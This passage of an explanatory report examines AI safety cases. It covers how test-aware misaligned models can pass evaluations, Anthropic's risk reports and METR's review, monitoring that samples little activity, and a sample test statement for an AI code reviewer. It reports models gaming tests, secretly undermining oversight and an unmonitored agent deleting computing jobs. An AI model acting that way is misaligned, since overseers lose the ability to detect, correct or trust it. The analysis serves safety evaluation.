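A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear engineers began using safety cases in 1965, and AI companies now publish similar arguments about their models.

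Kovařík and colleagues show how much such an argument can depend on its assumptions. In their coding assistant example, suppose the company starts with a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned one writes insecure code in 1% of tasks. If the assistant passes all 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls to less than 1 in 20,000. But a strategic assistant that can't tell tests from real work would pass 37% of the time, so the same result would leave a 27% chance that it is misaligned. If it can recognise every test, the chance stays at 50%.

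This problem arose in 2026 with Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's main arguments included that it had looked for dangerous misalignment in simulated scenarios, the model's internal workings and records of its use, and had found no evidence of it. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible, but doubted that the search was sensitive enough, because the model may have recognised some of the tests and the search had missed some mild misbehaviour. In Mayo's terms, METR was questioning the severity of the test. METR also said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

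Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 similarly relies on absence of evidence. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a blog post that explains the report, says its most important claim is that current models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight secretly. Part of the case for this claim is a chain of probabilities like the 78% above: a misaligned model would probably try several times, some attempts would happen where Anthropic was watching, and Anthropic would detect at least one and respond.

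The main limit on Anthropic's monitoring is how little activity it covers. According to the blog rud.is (2026), the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened in an area where it sampled only 0.2% of activity. A monitor that catches 95% of the bad actions it checks would catch about 0.2% of all bad actions there. If a model misbehaved 100 times, the chance of catching it at least once would be about 17%. The blog also describes an unmonitored agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs. People noticed only because the jobs were gone.

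The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a bigger gap. For about 50,000 contractors, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they flagged. The filters' test results, however good, could not support any claim about these conversations.

A company can also overstate how much of its oversight it has tested. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that a red team had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system.

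Safety engineers have a broader objection to relying on tests. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that AI safety cases mostly argue that developers looked for problems before release and found none. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their development, and testing is only one part of the argument for their safety. The company with the code reviewer could likewise strengthen its case without planting more flaws, for example by stopping coding agents from changing build settings or requiring a second reviewer for changes to access control.

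Testing is still useful despite these objections, but each one limits which adversaries and systems a result can cover. Some of the reports state such limits. Anthropic (2025) set out the conditions under which its first report of this kind, on Claude Opus 4, would also cover later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met those conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

### A model test statement

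Readers often can't do these calculations because companies leave out the numbers. Kaur looked at nine public documents about advanced AI models and found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to judge whether the trials were independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that readers need to know the number of attempts and the rule for stopping, because the success rate per attempt can be very different from the chance of eventually succeeding.

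The auditors could publish a statement like this one, which uses the results from the earlier table of classes and difficulty levels, where the reviewer caught 53 of 60 flaws:

| Item | Entry for version 4 of the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Claim | The reviewer catches more than half of the hard flaws that the author below would write in the tested classes, and most of the easier ones. We do not claim that it would stop an author who learns from its comments. |
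| Adversary | An AI agent as capable as the best coding model we expect to use before June 2027. It had read the reviewer's instructions but saw no verdicts until the test was over. |
| Difficulty range | From −2.0 to 1.4, where 0 is the average ability of our panel of reviewers. We tested nothing harder. |
| Results by level | Easy: 16 of 16. Medium: 20 of 22. Hard: 17 of 22. If the flaws are independent, we have 95% confidence for each level that the true rate is at least 83%, 74% and 58% respectively. At the measured rate, an author who submits three hard flaws gets at least one through 54% of the time. |
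| False positives | The reviewer flagged 9 of 240 sound changes (3.8%). |
| Designer checks | The AI agent that wrote the flaws beat three of four deliberately weakened copies of the reviewer, but not the one with the subtlest weakness. In a separate exercise, two teams found 29 ways to beat the reviewer and probably missed at least 21 more. |
| Coverage gaps | We planted no hard flaws that span several files and no medium or hard omissions. We tested nothing outside the four classes. |
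| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the reviewer's model or instructions change, if we start using a more capable coding agent, or if an incident reveals a new class of flaw. |

The evidence for the main claim is good, because a reviewer that caught only half of the hard flaws would catch 17 or more out of 22 less than 1% of the time. A buyer can also see that the reviewer would be a poor defence against an author who gets three attempts, and could add a second check for the most sensitive code.

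A reviewer that passes 60 of 60 cases is not necessarily better than one that passes 53. It may be much better than version 4, but it may also have recognised 60 copies of one obvious mistake, or be a program that rejects every change. To find out which, a buyer would have to ask the seller for the same eight entries, starting with who wrote the 60 flaws and how many of them a weaker reviewer missed.
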